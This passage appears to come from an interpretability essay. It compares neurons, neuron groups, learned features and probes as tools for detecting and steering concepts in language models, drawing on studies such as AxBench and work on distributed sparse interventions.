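Learned features have also done poorly as steering vectors. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues took lists of concepts from the labels of existing features in two Gemma-2 models, 500 for each of four layers. Although this choice might favour the features, they did worse than difference-in-means at both detecting concepts and steering. Difference-in-means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Of all the methods tested, prompting steered best.

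Prompting beat learned features in AxBench, but this doesn't help locate a concept in the model, because asking a chatbot to mention volcanoes doesn't reveal which parts of it respond. Difference-in-means also beat learned features, which counts more against them. Part of that gap may come from the labels, which can misdescribe a feature's effect, just as they can a neuron's. AxBench did not test single neurons, so it doesn't show that they would have done better.

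### Groups of neurons that are active together

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, tried a middle course. They recorded the activations of one layer's neurons over many tokens in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and factorised it:

A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a group of neurons with a weight for each neuron, and Y records how strongly each group is present at each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so the method reconstructs the activations only by adding groups together. It also keeps only the largest weights in each group.

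Pushing a group adds the vector

z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …,

which is again one fixed vector. But the group comes from neurons that the model activates together on real text, so it isn't an arbitrary combination that happens to add up to a useful direction. This deals with part of the identifiability problem.

To test steering, Shafran and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B continue "I think that". They steered with each group at seven strengths and with both signs, sampled eight continuations per setting, and had GPT-4o-mini score them for the concept and for fluency. In every layer tested, the groups did better than sparse autoencoders, including autoencoders trained on the same data with the same number of features. They often matched or beat difference-in-means. At detecting concepts, the groups did about as well as publicly available autoencoders.

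Each feature's score is its best result over the 14 settings, which inflates every method's score, though probably to a similar extent. The lack of single neurons in the comparison is a bigger limitation, because we can't tell whether a group steers better than its strongest neuron would alone.

A smaller experiment on weekdays in GPT-2 Large gives more detail about how neurons share a concept. The researchers separated the neurons common to all seven weekday groups from those found in only one, then amplified each set and measured the change in the score of each day's name.

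| Amplified neurons | Score of that day's name | Scores of the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all seven days | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |
| Exclusive to Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Exclusive to Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Exclusive to Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |

The shared neurons barely affect which day the model names. They multiply the odds of "Monday" against "Tuesday" by e^(5.8 − 5.7), or about 1.1, while Monday's exclusive neurons multiply them by e^(2.0 + 0.8), or about 16. This looks like composition, with one set of neurons for the general idea of a day and smaller sets for specific days. The evidence that the shared neurons promote days in particular is weaker than the evidence about the exclusive ones, because the published scores cover only the names of days. A rise of 5.8 in the score for "Monday" makes it more likely only if the scores of other words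 rose less.

Testing a single neuron could give a misleading result for either set. Activating a shared neuron might make the model write "Monday" in a packing list, and someone who had mostly seen the neuron active on mentions of Monday would call it the Monday neuron. The neuron could induce the concept and normally contribute to it without being specific to it. Activating an exclusive neuron for Tuesday might have no visible effect, because it mostly suppresses the other days and needs the shared neurons to make any day likely.

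### Small sets spread across layers

A group of neurons can span more than one layer. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for the smallest sets of units that would make a model perform a task. They call these units neurons, but the units are coordinates of attention-head outputs, so the numbers below don't carry over directly to MLP neurons.

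The method first measures how much each unit's activation differs between prompts where the model does the task and prompts where it doesn't. It multiplies this difference by how sensitive the right answer is to the unit, which gives a first estimate of the effect of pushing that unit. Then it repeatedly adjusts which units it pushes and how strongly, re-estimating the effects with the current pushes in place.

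The 12 tasks included naming a country's capital and picking the fruit out of a list. The prompts gave no examples of the task, so the unmodified models averaged between 1% and 28%. Pushing 64 units raised the averages to between 86% and 98%. In Qwen3-8B, between 4 and 32 units were often enough. Function vectors, an established method that adds one dense vector at one layer, reached 33% to 63% in the two models that allowed the comparison, even with the best layer chosen for each task.

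Spreading the units across layers helped most when there were few of them. With 64 or more, units from a single layer could also work. The units also depended on one another. The researchers took the 16 units with the highest estimated effect on a translation task in Llama-3.2-3B and pushed some of them one at a time. A few lowered the score of the right answer. When units were pushed in pairs, the best strength differed between the two. So if a unit fails to induce a behaviour alone, that is weak evidence that it contributes nothing to the behaviour.

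Open-ended concepts took more units. On AxBench, sets of 64 performed about as well as older dense methods, and larger sets did better. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts, including topics and grammatical patterns, that sets of 256 units could steer in Gemma-2-9B. They found 81 units that appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so each set contained, on average, at least 65 of these shared units (0.8 × 81).

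A unit that helps to induce almost every concept would look like a "volcano unit" to anyone who tested only volcanoes. The other units in each concept's set were more specific, since concepts whose sets overlapped more tended to be related in meaning. Pushing a chosen neuron and scoring the answers for several unrelated concepts would catch this false specificity, but comparing the neuron with random ones would not.

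These experiments measure how few units can induce a behaviour when an optimiser chooses them. They don't show that the model uses the same units when it does the task unaided. The starting strengths come from natural differences in activation, which connects them somewhat to normal use, but the optimiser can then change them.

### Changing a probe and changing the text

What counts as inducing a concept also matters. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) intervened on neurons selected for five personality traits. They measured the effect on the model's own answer and on the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the trait from the residual stream.

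The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked it to name the trait that each described. They ranked the model's neurons by how well their values just before the nonlinearity separated one trait from the rest. Then they set the neurons for the desired trait to very high values and those for the correct trait to very low ones.

| | Probe | Generated answer |
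|---|---|---|
| Neurons changed | top 30% of layer 16 | top 30% of the whole model |
| Switch to the desired trait | above 80% for some traits | up to roughly 50% |
| Switches to a third trait | few | frequent for some traits, often to extraversion |

Changing only layer 16 affected the probe's output but almost never the model's answer. The researchers had to change about 138,000 neurons to get even the weaker effect on answers.

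The probe's sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. A linear probe scores trait k as

pₖ · h + bₖ,

where h is the residual stream. Adding a vector v to the stream changes that score by pₖ · v. Harada and Hamada chose neurons that distinguish the traits, so v is likely to point in the direction that the probe reads, and a large enough v will then change its verdict. No later layer has to respond. If someone pushed a volcano neuron and checked the result with a volcano probe, a positive result would show hardly anything about whether the model would mention volcanoes.

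The study shows that the probe result can't substitute for checking the text the model produces. It doesn't show that text is always hard to change, because the intervention had to override a statement that plainly described a different trait, and the model had only one token in which to answer. A benign prompt contains no such conflicting statement.

### The 2026 case for neurons

In the past year, several groups have argued that researchers gave up on neurons too early. There is a good theoretical reason to treat neurons as special. One can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour (apart from some details of normalisation), but this doesn't work for neurons because the gate acts on each one separately.

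For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the MLP block's output, which earlier comparisons had used. When they used a better method to estimate each unit's effect, circuits built from neurons were as small as those built from learned features. This answers the objection that accounting for a behaviour takes far more neurons than features. It doesn't address the problem of polysemantic neurons, because two hundred neurons could account for verb agreement while each also had several other functions.

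Cammarata disputes the evidence for superposition. One famous circuit in the image model InceptionV1 appeared to store a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit in 2019 with Chris Olah, now says that nothing later in the network uses the combination. The network's last layer also had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret.

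Cammarata thinks the remaining cases mostly come from one meaning growing into neighbouring ones. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". In the preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

I find the retrained image model more persuasive than the audit's percentages, which depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job, as Cammarata acknowledges. The essay presents its thesis as a working hypothesis. An older paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, reported in 2025 that combinations of neurons explained AlexNet, an early image network, more completely than single neurons did, and were easier to interpret. If Cammarata is right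 about architecture, that result may reflect how early networks were built more than how neurons behave in general.

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues defines a neuron's job more carefully. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Modes are closer to the specificity claim than a list of top-activating passages is, because they include the neuron's effects. But Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and even their Colorado neuron has a rare mode for tornadoes.

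*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) more directly challenges their finding that the model hardly needs its weakest activations. They had tested one mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised blocks, called experts, and did not alter the shared block that processes every token. inneratom-ai reports that with the shared block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, compared with 7.8% of the expert neurons.

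The same post measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These neurons serve the whole prediction, so the count doesn't measure how many take part in one concept. Still, "sparse" use can involve many neurons, and a neuron with one clear role can be among hundreds of thousands needed for the same token.

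Another criticism is that a neuron with one function on ordinary text might have a different one on unusual prompts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters recalls that interpretability was supposed to help anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Amplifying a neuron on a benign prompt deliberately creates an unusual internal state, so the neuron's behaviour on ordinary text can't guarantee a clean result.

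### Overlap in the stream

The two sides may be partly describing different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the need for compression is much greater in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The proportions in Qwen3-8B make this plausible. It has 442,368 neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so there are 108 neurons for each dimension of the stream they share.

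This arrangement would make amplification results harder to interpret, because a neuron could respond to only one concept while its write vector overlapped with those of other neurons. The neuron described earlier adds a vector of length at most 6 on ordinary text and 30 when pushed. If the direction for an unrelated concept, such as glaciers, has a cosine of 0.1 with that write vector, the neuron adds at most 0.6 along the glacier direction on ordinary text and 3 when pushed. If glacier neurons also normally write vectors of length 6, the push supplies half their usual signal. The model might then include crampons in the packing list, even though the neuron has nothing to do with glaciers on ordinary text.

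Shone and Dunlap come closest to the relevant test because they studied what neurons write. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is a good answer to the argument that a neuron with varied inputs must have a jumbled output. It is a weaker answer to the specificity claim, because the count concerns natural activations and a neuron's positive and negative poles could each add one concept, with the two concepts unrelated.

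The count also depends on which concepts the J-lens can detect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes these as a small privileged set that a model can put into words, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A neuron might add one concept with a name and something else that no word captures, and the lens would show only the first. This hardly matters for a claim that the neuron makes volcanoes appear in a packing list, but it does matter for a claim that the neuron does nothing else.

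In their practical tests, the chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They were usually worse at detecting concepts than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search. Steering well requires only that a neuron's write vector can induce the concept, while detecting well requires the neuron to be active whenever the concept is present and inactive otherwise. A neuron that shares a concept with others may miss many of the cases the others cover.
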